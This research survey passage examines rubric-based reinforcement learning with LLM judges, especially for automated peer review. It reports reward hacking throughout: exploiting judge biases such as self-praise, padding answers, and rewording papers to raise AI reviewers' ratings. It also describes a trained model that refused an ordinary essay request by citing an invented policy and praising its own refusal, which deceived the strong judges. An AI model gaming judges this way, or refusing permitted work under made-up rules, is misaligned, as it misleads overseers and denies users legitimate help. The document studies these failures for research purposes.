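Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge had credited a criterion and the whole panel had rejected it. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence what the judge had failed to enforce, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three mistakes were about equally common. The criteria and review sentences below are invented, and in each row a judge making the mistake would mark the criterion as met:

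| Mistake | Share of cases | Invented criterion for a peer review | What the review says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | Points out that test scans appear in the training data and explains how this affects the reported accuracy | "Some scans appear in both sets." |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | Asks the authors to repeat the test on patients who are not in the training data | "It is unclear how well the program would generalise." |
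| Matching the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | Says the comparison with the earlier program is unfair because that program was trained on fewer scans | "The comparison with earlier programs could be stronger." |

The first reviewer at least found the leak. The other two sentences would fit thousands of papers, so a review model that learned to write them could earn undeserved credit on nearly all of them. Criteria with several parts may be especially common in reviewing, because a useful criticism usually includes a claim, the evidence for it and its consequences.

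The grading instructions told the judges that a criterion with several parts counts only if every part holds, so stating the rule is evidently not enough. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that judging by rubric is difficult for models in general, not just for one model. They may be right, but a single model described every case and was told to leave out the subject matter, which could have made the cases look more alike than they were.

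*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested judges more directly, by deleting content from answers. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 medical answers that had earned credit in training, removing whatever met a particular criterion and leaving the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases where it had credited the full answer, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed general remarks instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content therefore lowered the rate by only 11 points more than removing general remarks did.

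GPT-5.5 may sometimes have left some of the required content in place, which would make the judges seem less accurate than they are. But one of Fan and Yoon's examples shows that a judge can accept very little as meeting a criterion. A patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent operation, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines vary by region, and the judge marks the criterion as met.

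Judges can also have preferences unrelated to the criteria. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would learn to exploit such preferences. They added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a set format, good wishes or praise for itself. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. The model that learned to praise itself in medical answers scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after the same training without the bonus. Because the researchers chose the bias themselves, this is good evidence that the bias caused the lower score.

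On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model learned to exploit some of the judge's biases much sooner than others. It began to exploit the bonus for particular words at around step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at around step 478. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the favoured feature already correlated with good answers. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the result is worrying for reviews because their length and polish often correlate with quality.

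### What the rubric leaves out

A strong judge makes fewer of these mistakes, but it applies the same rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal came from what the researchers had asked them to judge. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained model got worse:

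| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had also grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer answers made more claims, and so more false ones, although the share of claims that were false did not clearly rise with the rubric score.

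Mahmoud and colleagues point to the make-up of the rubrics, in which presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Disclaimers are easier to add than medical facts are to learn, and the share met for criteria that required a specific factual statement rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%, though these criteria held about half of the weight.

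Rubrics tend to check for what should be present, which is hard to avoid because it is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it could go wrong. Rewards for review models have the same tendency. One component of the reward in *ProReviewer* (2026) checks that a review has a summary, at least one strength, at least one weakness and an overall score. Four empty sentences could pass this check, though other components rate the review's technical depth and whether its criticisms are based on the paper. *ActReview* (2026) notes a related weakness in generic criteria. A criterion that rewards asking for "additional experiments" rewards the request whether or not the paper actually lacks a robustness test or a comparison with an earlier method.

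Suppose a review rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine are presence criteria, which require the review to summarise the paper, name a strength and a weakness, comment on the methods, results, related work and writing, and suggest an experiment and a revision. The tenth is an absence criterion, which requires the review to make no false claim about the paper.

A sound review of the paper on medical scans summarises it, names the leak as a weakness, discusses the methods and the inflated results, and tells the authors how to separate the data. It meets five presence criteria and makes no false claim, so it scores 0.6. A padded review with a sentence or two on each of the nine topics scores 0.9, even though it wrongly says that the authors never report their sample size.

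The judge made no mistake in either case. A judge that missed the false claim would have given the padded review 1.0. Catching the claim lowers that score by 0.1, which still leaves the padded review well ahead.

Giving the absence criterion more weight would help up to a point. It would need more than four times the weight of each other criterion to put the sound review ahead. Even then, a padded review without false claims would get full marks, because no criterion penalises padding. Extra weight also has no effect when every review in a GRPO group contains a false claim, because a deduction they all share cancels out. This is likely to happen more often as reviews get longer.

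This may be why reweighting did so little in *Eat Your Precision*, by Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026). They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and rubrics from the same collection, with a newer judge. The share of presence criteria met rose by 15.0 percentage points and the share of absence criteria met fell by 3.2, close to the earlier figures. The answers became nearly four times as long, and GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred them to the original model's only 3.1% of the time. Giving the absence criteria more weight raised that to 8.5% and hardly changed the length. Adding two general criteria, that everything in the answer be necessary and that everything be correct, raised it from 3.1% to only 4.3%.

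### Missing criteria or the way of adding them up

In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, presence criteria are only correlated with worse answers. They did not train on rubrics with a different balance, and they say their analysis does not establish a cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports experiments that change one thing at a time. It attributes the worse answers more to adding up the criteria, which lets minor points outweigh the decisive one, than to the criteria themselves.

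The experiments used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with three training runs for each. Training the smaller model on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria, which doctors had agreed on and which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a prompt said only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

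The researchers then varied the training:

| Training reward | Score on the doctors' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group is met | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 |

Shortening the answers recovered only about one point, so length was evidently not the main cause. Changing how the criteria were combined recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 points lost, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single mark for the whole rubric did better than a fixed sum. But most of the loss remained, so gaps in the rubric could still explain much of it. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points.

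Both explanations can be true at once. In the invented example, the padded review wins partly because the scores are summed in a way that lets its four extra points outweigh the false claim, and partly because the rubric does not penalise padding. A developer who fixed only one of these problems would still sometimes reward padded reviews.

The verdicts given without a rubric are also open to some doubt. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed their panel to rate five qualities, pay special attention to factual correctness, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. That is sensible advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers, and a more neutral prompt might have narrowed the margin. Ryu and colleagues used the same prompt for their main comparison, so their result cannot rule this out.

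The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared a rubric-trained model's answers to science questions with the untrained model's, without using a rubric. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers about 90% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them about 1% of the time. Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in creative writing. The evidence that rubric training makes answers worse is therefore much firmer for medicine than for science, and there is no comparable evidence for reviews.

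A benchmark built from rubrics can miss the problem. The HealthBench score of Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge model rose even though the panel, judging without a rubric, thought its answers had become worse. Presence criteria carry 76% of the weight in HealthBench, so the benchmark rewards much the same habits as the training did.

### Judges that reason before scoring

If judges make mistakes because they decide too quickly, reasoning before they score might help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general instructions, such as requests for essays. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, in imitation of GPT-OSS-120B's. The researchers then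 trained three models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

Judges without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models trained against them reached the top mark from their own judge, while the marks GPT-OSS-120B gave them fell sharply. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it, even when the largest had a rubric that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each instruction.

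Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters only seemed to solve the problem. GPT-OSS-120B's marks now rose along with the training judge's, but Liu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B had given a 9 to an answer that refused the task. The user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The trained model, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B, refused and said that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then added a line suggesting that the response had ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

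The model used the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 answers that the researchers inspected. They rewrote the instructions for the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to warn against the trick, but it still worked. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The model that used the trick scored 89.6% in creative writing there, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two models scored lower on that benchmark. A review model could conceivably learn something similar, such as inventing a conference rule that limits reviews to a summary and then praising its own review for following it.

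Ordinary validation would not have predicted which judges failed. On a fixed set of answers, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did (Krippendorff's α of 0.88 against 0.86). But when the judges were used in training, GPT-OSS-120B's marks for the trained models' answers collapsed with the 14-billion-parameter judge and rose with the 4-billion-parameter one, and the higher marks turned out to come from deceptive answers.

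GPT-OSS-120B was also the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, where the exploitation rate stayed low. Their runs ended before step 500, whereas Liu and colleagues saw the steep rise in marks only after 700 to 1,000 steps. The set-ups differ too much to compare directly, but a low rate over a short run is weak evidence that a judge will stay reliable over a longer one.

A panel of strong models also differs from a group of experts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The panel members scored between 79 and 81. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, about 75. By this test the strong judge was as good as the panel that was checking it, and the weak one was only moderately worse. The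 experts had marked answers from older models using different rubrics, so the figures show that the panel was generally competent, but not how often it was right about the trained models' answers.

Mathematics offers a check that does not depend on a model's opinion. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school-level word problems. The reward was a judge's confidence that the final answer was correct, and the judge did not see the right answer. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, while the judges accepted more and more answers in every pairing where Wang recorded this. The table shows the smaller model with three judges from the same family:

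| Size of judge (billion parameters) | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Answers correct, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| 3 | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| 7 | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |

A better judge limited the damage, but even the best of the three came to accept more answers without more of them being correct. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model's accuracy rose by about five points. The smaller model showed no clear gain, so the judge was not the only thing holding it back. All three judges are far weaker than those a developer would use today.

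In one of the wrong answers that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the larger model correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41.

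## What a high-scoring review can fail to do

A useful review finds real faults, prioritises the serious ones, helps the editor tell strong papers from weak ones, and adds something the other reviewers missed. A review can score well and fail at any of these. Most of the evidence comes from models that developers only prompted, or trained by SFT to imitate human reviews, so it shows which weaknesses a review model is likely to start with but not what training on a score does. Such training gives the model no incentive to correct weaknesses that don't lower its score.

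### Finding real faults

A score that counts criticisms rewards false ones as much as true ones, and false ones are common even in human reviews. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) call a point in a review "misinformed" if it is a question the paper already answers, or a weakness that is incorrect or rests on an incorrect premise about the paper. Fifteen graduate students in AI checked 657 points from reviews of 40 ICLR submissions, with three students judging each point. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed. The students often disagreed (median Krippendorff's α was 0.30), so these rates are rough.

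Criticisms that came with reasons were misinformed 17.7% of the time, compared with 5.9% for bare assertions. A bare assertion such as "The evaluation is weak" contains almost nothing a reader could prove wrong. "The evaluation is weak because the authors tested only 40 patients" is far more useful, but it is misinformed if they tested 400. A developer who subtracted points for misinformed criticisms would therefore push the review model towards vagueness, unless another part of the score rewarded reasons.

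The subtraction would also need a reliable judge. Ryu and colleagues had eight language models repeat the students' task. Models did better when they first wrote out every premise behind a criticism, including unstated ones, and then checked each one. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, this raised agreement with the students from an F1 of 0.19 to 0.46. But the models on average called 31.2% of all points misinformed, compared with the students' 17.8%, so a penalty based on their verdicts would fall on many sound criticisms. Those models date from 2025 or earlier and did not see figures or appendices, so a current judge with the whole paper would probably do better. However, *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false claims in reviews, reports that general-purpose fact-checking models still often confuse unsupported claims with legitimate critique.

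Imitating human reviews can teach a model to make complaints it has no basis for. In *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), DeepReview-14B, a model fine-tuned to write reviews, complained that a figure lacked clear axis labels, although it had received only the paper's text. For models trained on a score, there are only isolated examples of unfounded remarks, such as REMOR-U's that ZINC-250k was the easier dataset.

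### Catching the serious faults and putting them first

Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared human and AI reviews of 600 papers from three machine learning conferences: ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. A language model splits each review into separate statements and labels them, and formulas turn the labels into four measures:

- depth of analysis, which is higher when more of the review consists of supporting evidence and when that evidence refers to the paper or the literature
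- novelty assessment, or how well earlier literature supports what the review says about the paper's originality
- flaw identification and prioritisation, or what share of the paper's known flaws the review catches and whether it puts critical ones before minor ones
- constructiveness, which covers whether comments are specific, justified, polite and practical, and whether they propose solutions

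The known flaws are those that at least one human or AI reviewer raised and the judge upheld after reading the paper. A review can therefore get credit for a flaw that every other reviewer missed. Experts who rechecked a sample agreed with the judge about whether a flaw was valid 77% of the time.

| Reviewer | How developers built it | Depth | Novelty | Critical flaws caught | Minor flaws caught | Constructiveness |
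|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | – | 0.49 | 0.80 | 31.1% | 25.3% | 0.56 |
| Reviewer2 | prompting | 0.36 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 47.0% | 0.59 |
| DeepReview | fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.77 | 34.9% | 23.1% | 0.64 |
| TreeReview | prompting | 0.34 | 0.81 | 24.5% | 31.6% | 0.50 |
| CycleReviewer | fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.79 | 22.3% | 17.9% | 0.53 |
| SEA | fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.85 | 19.7% | 20.8% | 0.49 |

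Reviewer2 caught twice as many critical flaws as a human review, and it kept its lead when two other judges were used. DeepReview caught slightly more than a human review, and the other three systems caught fewer. Loc and colleagues mention REMOR as a system that *PRISM* could assess, but they did not test it, so the table provides no evidence about training on a score of that kind.

These measures were designed for comparing reviewers, and some would make poor rewards. The share of flaws caught never goes down when a review raises an invalid flaw, so a model trained to maximise it would score best by listing every complaint that might apply. At least 3.6% of the flaws that Reviewer2 raised were invalid, as were at least 16.2% of CycleReviewer's. The true rates are probably higher, because the judge seldom rejected generic complaints.

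The novelty measure favours reviews that accept a paper's claim to novelty. A reviewer's claim that the paper is novel counts as supported if the search finds no close earlier work, but a claim that it is unoriginal counts only if the search finds the particular paper that came first. SEA had the highest novelty score and called the contribution novel in 83% of its claims about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers. When researchers checked the search, it had found enough evidence to judge only 17% of claims.

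All six kinds of reviewer scored 0.97 or 0.98 for the order in which they raised flaws, but much of this is due to the formula, which gives even poor orderings a high score. A critical flaw counts 2 and a minor one 1, each divided by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its position, and the total is divided by the total for the best possible order. A review that raises nine minor flaws and then a critical one has them in the worst possible order, yet it gets 4.83 out of a possible 5.54, or 0.87. As one part of a larger reward, the measure would give a model little reason to move a leak of test data ahead of nine remarks about punctuation. The judge and the experts also agreed only modestly on which flaws were critical (κ = 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

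### Separating strong papers from weak ones

A review model could praise and criticise every paper in the same proportions, earn a high score each time, and leave the editor no better informed about which to accept. To look for this, Loc and colleagues compared the *PRISM* scores of reviews of accepted and rejected papers. Human reviews caught 4.9 percentage points more of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, and scored higher on novelty when the paper was accepted. The AI systems' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, except that DeepReview ordered flaws slightly better for accepted papers.

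The finding is weaker evidence against AI reviewers than it first appears, because the human reviews helped determine which papers were rejected. A paper is more likely to be rejected when its reviewers catch a critical flaw, so human reviews of rejected papers would identify more critical flaws even if reviewers caught them by luck. The comparison also uses the scores given to reviews and ignores the ratings that reviews give to papers.

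In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) prompted GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to review 300 ICLR 2026 submissions on matched topics. A third of the papers had been accepted as talks, a third had been accepted as posters, and the rest had been rejected. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, with medians of 6 for accepted and 4 for rejected papers from both GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 8 and 6 from Gemini. None of the models rated talks significantly above posters, but human reviewers did, with medians of 6.5 for talks and 5.3 for posters. Prompted models can evidently separate good papers from bad ones but are less able to pick out the best.

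The decisions in that study had again drawn on the human ratings but not on the models' ratings. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) offers a fairer comparison. A detector had labelled 21% of the official ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, and 8,015 papers had at least one such review and at least one with a human contribution, so the people deciding saw both kinds. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the average human rating ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, and the average AI rating did so 71% of the time. Some of the gap may come from averaging more human reviews than AI ones per paper, or from area chairs discounting reviews that looked machine-written.

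Rewarding a model for matching human ratings would not be a safe fix, because human ratings cluster and a model can do well by guessing a typical one. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) found that always guessing 2.5 on a five-point scale beat the language models tested on submissions to ARR. *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) found that the small model Qwen3-8B came closer to human ratings than GPT-5.2 did, with an average error of 1.03 points against 1.14. Yet Qwen3-8B's reviews covered only 25% of the weaknesses in the best-matching human review, compared with 42% for GPT-5.2.

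No term in Taechoyotin and Acuna's rewards depends on the quality of the paper under review. Praise for a very weak paper gets the same reward as praise for an excellent one, and in REM-CTX, criticism fell during training. Training on such a reward could make reviews of accepted and rejected papers more alike. This would be easy to check, but no one seems to have published a test.

### Adding an independent opinion

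Editors ask several people to review a paper partly because each may notice something different. Suppose three reviewers of the paper on medical scans each have a 40% chance of spotting the leaked test data. If they work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If all three reviews come from models that notice exactly the same things, the chance stays at 40%. Even if better training raised it to 60%, the editor would be less likely to learn of the leak than with three independent reviewers at 40%. A score calculated for each review separately would reflect the improvement from 40% to 60% but not the loss of independence.

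Human reviewers mostly notice different flaws. In *PRISM*, 83.6% of the valid flaws raised by people were noticed by only one reviewer, so a paper's human reviewers together catch many more of its critical flaws than the 31% that one reviewer catches.

Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews are by converting each one into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and comparing the vectors. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. For 60 ICLR papers, they generated reviews by prompting GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

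| Reviews compared | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Different reviews of the same paper | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.47 | 0.65 (GPT-5.1), 0.55 (Claude) |

Similar reviews of different papers are harder to defend than similar reviews of the same paper, which may only mean that two reviewers spotted the same fatal flaw. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one model against many people, and a single person's reviews of different papers would also resemble each other. But a conference that used one model for every paper would get this repetition. Among the real ICLR reviews, the difference was much smaller (0.486 for AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest), perhaps because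 people used different models and prompts, and some of the supposedly human reviews may also have had AI help.

Fine-tuned models may be worse than prompted ones at producing varied reviews. In *ScholarPeer*, Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had each system write three reviews of the same paper, then measured diversity by subtracting the reviews' average similarity from 1. Human reviews scored 0.43 and prompted systems mostly between 0.20 and 0.26. Four fine-tuned models scored only 0.01 or 0.02, which means they wrote practically the same review each time. These models were mostly smaller and older than the prompted ones, so the training method may not be the only cause.

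Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, ran a more controlled test. They fine-tuned copies of one review model on different mixtures of official and AI-written reviews, keeping everything else the same. Training only on AI-written reviews, rather than only on official ones, reduced the average distance between reviews of the same paper by about 11%, from 0.159 to 0.142. The ratings also bunched together, with the share of papers rated 3 falling from 20.1% to 11.2%. This shows that a model's reviews can become more uniform when it imitates AI reviews, but the researchers did not use a score as a reward.

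A shared score is likely to have a similar effect, because a template that scores well on one paper will probably do so on the next, and GRPO would keep reinforcing it. The usual rewards give no credit for raising points that other reviews leave out. Two developers could start from different models and still reinforce the same habits if they used the same score, and neither model would learn to check for problems that the score ignores. Their reviews would then seem independent but miss the same problems.

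This is an inference, since nobody appears to have trained several review models on one score and compared the results. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, warns that reinforcement learning can severely limit how varied a model's outputs can be, because maximising the expected reward favours a few successful answers. But *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the effect depends on earlier training. Reinforcement learning further reduced diversity in a family of models that still had some, but increased it on most tasks in a family that had lost nearly all of it. REMOR went through SFT first, so its reviews may have become uniform before GRPO began. Comparing several reviews of each paper from before and after GRPO would show which stage was responsible.

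### Judging the science and not the wording

Just as rewording a review can raise its score, authors can reword a paper to get a better rating from an AI reviewer. Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering". They gave a language model a paper's source text and an AI review of the paper, asked for a rewrite, and sent the new version back to the AI reviewers. The rewrite involved no new experiments and cost about $0.25. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, ratings rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewritten papers used words such as "robust" and "consistent" more often, and their abstracts and introductions became more alike.

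Some of the rewrites went beyond wording and added interpretations that the results did not support. Hatzel and colleagues therefore tested a stricter version that allowed only superficial edits, repeated over ten rounds. Ratings rose for about a third of the papers and fell for about a fifth. When the same model reviewed the unedited papers again, ratings rose about as often as they fell, so the edits did have some effect. A looser prompt modelled on the one Baumann and colleagues used made hardly any difference, and letting the model invent results worked less well than cosmetic editing. Rewriting can evidently raise ratings, but not reliably. Neither experiment shows whether human reviewers would also have preferred the edited papers, and some of the edits may have made them clearer.

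Both studies used prompted reviewers. For a model trained on a score, the risk depends on how the score uses the manuscript's text. Taechoyotin and Acuna's METEOR term rewards overlap between the review and the manuscript. If a manuscript repeatedly describes its results as "robust", a review that repeats the word earns credit, while one that explains in different words why the results are fragile earns less.

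### The reviews that papers actually get

Human reviews fail at these jobs too, so it would be unfair to compare an AI review with an ideal one that few papers receive. By the figures above, about one human criticism in seven is misinformed, and a single human review misses more than two thirds of known critical flaws. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.31 between human ratings of the same paper. They also cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two committees considered the same submissions, and one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. A review model that makes some false claims could still improve on what many authors get now. Respondents to a survey at the AAAI-26 conference preferred its AI reviews on six of nine criteria.

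Baumann and colleagues accept that human reviewing is flawed, but argue that its errors are spread across people and partly cancel out when an editor combines several reviews. Reviews from similar models are more likely to share the same errors. This is a good argument against replacing a whole panel with one model, though the NeurIPS experiment suggests that plenty of human error remains after reviews are combined. Not all human disagreement is valuable either, since a review can differ from the others because its criticism is misinformed.

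The argument is much weaker against adding one AI review to a human panel. In the 60-paper sample, AI ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.15, close to the 0.14 between human reviewers that Hatzel and colleagues quote from the same study. AI ratings correlated with each other at 0.49. The first AI review may therefore be about as independent of the human reviews as another human review would be, while a second AI review would probably repeat much of the first. But low correlation can also come from noise, so the first AI review is worth adding only if its claims about the paper are true.

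## Rewards taken from authors, citations and known errors

A sentence classifier cannot determine whether a criticism is true, and a judge that reads the paper still makes mistakes. Some developers therefore reward a review for agreeing with something outside its text, such as the authors' reply, human reviewers' ratings, the paper's later citations or an error planted in advance. Fluent writing does not change any of these, but they are still proxies, and a model can learn to make criticisms that authors accept even when they are wrong.

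### What authors agree to change

Many conferences let authors answer their reviews before the decision. These rebuttals show which criticisms the authors accepted and what they offered to do about them. *ActReview* presents a model trained on about 40,000 weaknesses raised by reviewers, each paired with the authors' answer. They come from 15,819 papers submitted to ICLR, NeurIPS and EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference.

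GPT-5.4 split the reviews into individual weaknesses, matched each one to the relevant part of the rebuttal, and rewrote the pair as a more useful review comment. For example, a reviewer might say only that the paper tests too few components of a method, and the authors might reply with a list of the components they have now tested. The rewritten comment asks for those tests and explains where to report them and what they would show. It does not mention the rebuttal, which the review model never receives. Annotators checked 500 rewritten comments and accepted 84.8%. The most common fault was a suggestion that the rebuttal did not clearly support.

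The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The model takes a paper and one of 17 types of weakness, states what is wrong, and then suggests a revision. They used 90% of the examples for SFT and the other 10% for GRPO.

For GRPO, GPT-5.4 wrote a rubric for each example from reference comments and several attempts by the model after SFT. Those attempts showed how this model tended to fail, which eases the problem Gunjal and colleagues suspected in their rubrics, whose writer had to guess at another model's mistakes. For a paper about point clouds, which are sets of points that represent a shape, the rubric rewards noticing that the authors judged an artificial example only by eye, and penalises stock complaints about missing comparisons.

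Each rubric has hard constraints and weighted requirements. A comment that breaks a hard constraint, for instance by inventing something about the paper or addressing the wrong weakness, gets a reward of zero. Otherwise GPT-5.4 rates each requirement from 1 to 5, and the reward is the weighted average, rescaled to between 0 and 1. High ratings therefore cannot offset a false claim, as they could in an ordinary weighted sum. GRPO also gives a single zero in a group a large negative advantage. If seven of the eight comments in a group get 0.6 and the eighth gets 0, the seven each have an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth has −2.65.

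This works only if something detects the violation. When the researchers used the same kind of score for evaluation, a fixed program checked the hard constraints. Such a program can catch a missing heading or the word "rebuttal", but not an invented dataset. The researchers don't make clear whether GPT-5.4 checked the constraints for the training reward.

To see how much the tailored rubrics mattered, the researchers trained the model with two simpler rewards as well. One was GPT-5.4's direct rating of each comment, and the other used a fixed rubric for every paper. GPT-5.4 then marked the results:

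| Training | Claims: technical accuracy | Claims: overall | Suggestions: actionability | Suggestions: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| GRPO, direct rating by the judge | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO, rubric for each example | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

The fixed rubric was no better than skipping GRPO. The tailored rubrics did best on every measure, but GPT-5.4 wrote them, assigned the rewards and scored the results, so part of their lead may reflect its own preferences. In a separate check, Claude and human annotators, like GPT-5.4, rated the final model above three other systems, but they did not check the comparison of rewards.

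Two annotators with reviewing experience also did a blind comparison of the final model's comments with those of other systems on 200 examples. Counting ties as half a win, the model's suggestions won 56.8% of comparisons with GPT-5.1. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, they won 63.5% on how directly an author could act on them. On technical accuracy, the model won 49.6% of comparisons with GPT-5.1 for claims and 51.3% for suggestions. The researchers call this a remaining gap, although the figures are close to a tie. Matching GPT-5.1 is a good result for such a small model, but the training seems to have made its comments easier to use than GPT-5.1's without making them any more accurate.

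A further test used 175 weaknesses that independent reviewers had found in 50 newer papers without seeing the official reviews or rebuttals. Annotators found technical errors in 28.0% of the model's comments and 29.1% of GPT-5.1's. They also found that the model presented one possible fix as the only acceptable one in 17.1% of its comments, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.1. The figure was already 19.4% after SFT, so the habit came from the training examples, not the reward. Rebuttals record only the fix that the authors chose, so a model could plausibly learn the habit from them.

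### Saying nothing when nothing is wrong

The model answers questions about one type of weakness at a time, so it should answer "None" when a paper does not have that weakness. But every training example contained a weakness that a reviewer had raised, so "None" was never the right answer in training. To test this, the researchers paired papers with types of weakness that no reviewer had raised, and kept 360 pairs in which GPT-5.4 also found the weakness absent. One researcher rechecked 29 of these and agreed on 27.

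| Model | Correctly answers "None" when the weakness is absent | Makes a claim when a reviewer raised the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | 12.2% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.4% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.7% | 96.7% |
| ActReview after SFT | 71.4% | 96.2% |
| ActReview after GRPO | 78.3% | 95.4% |

Suppose a paper has four of the 17 types of weakness, and an editor asks about all 17. At these rates, the final ActReview model would find 3.8 of the four and invent about 2.8 others, while GPT-5.1 would find 3.9 and invent about 8.9. The real number of invented weaknesses could be higher, because the researchers preferred to test absent weaknesses from categories that no reviewer had mentioned, and these are probably easier to rule out. This is still some of the best evidence that a trained review model can learn not to criticise everything. Most of the improvement had appeared by the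 end of SFT, so the hard constraints can explain only the last seven points.

### The limits of authors' approval

*GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung et al., 2026) used authors' responses more directly. It counted a comment as successful if the reviewed paper's authors agreed it was valid and promised to revise the paper or take up the point in future work. GPT-4.1 labelled the comments on about 19,000 ICLR papers. Mun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the successful comments, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to favour the better one. In some pairs, the better text was the one with more successful comments.

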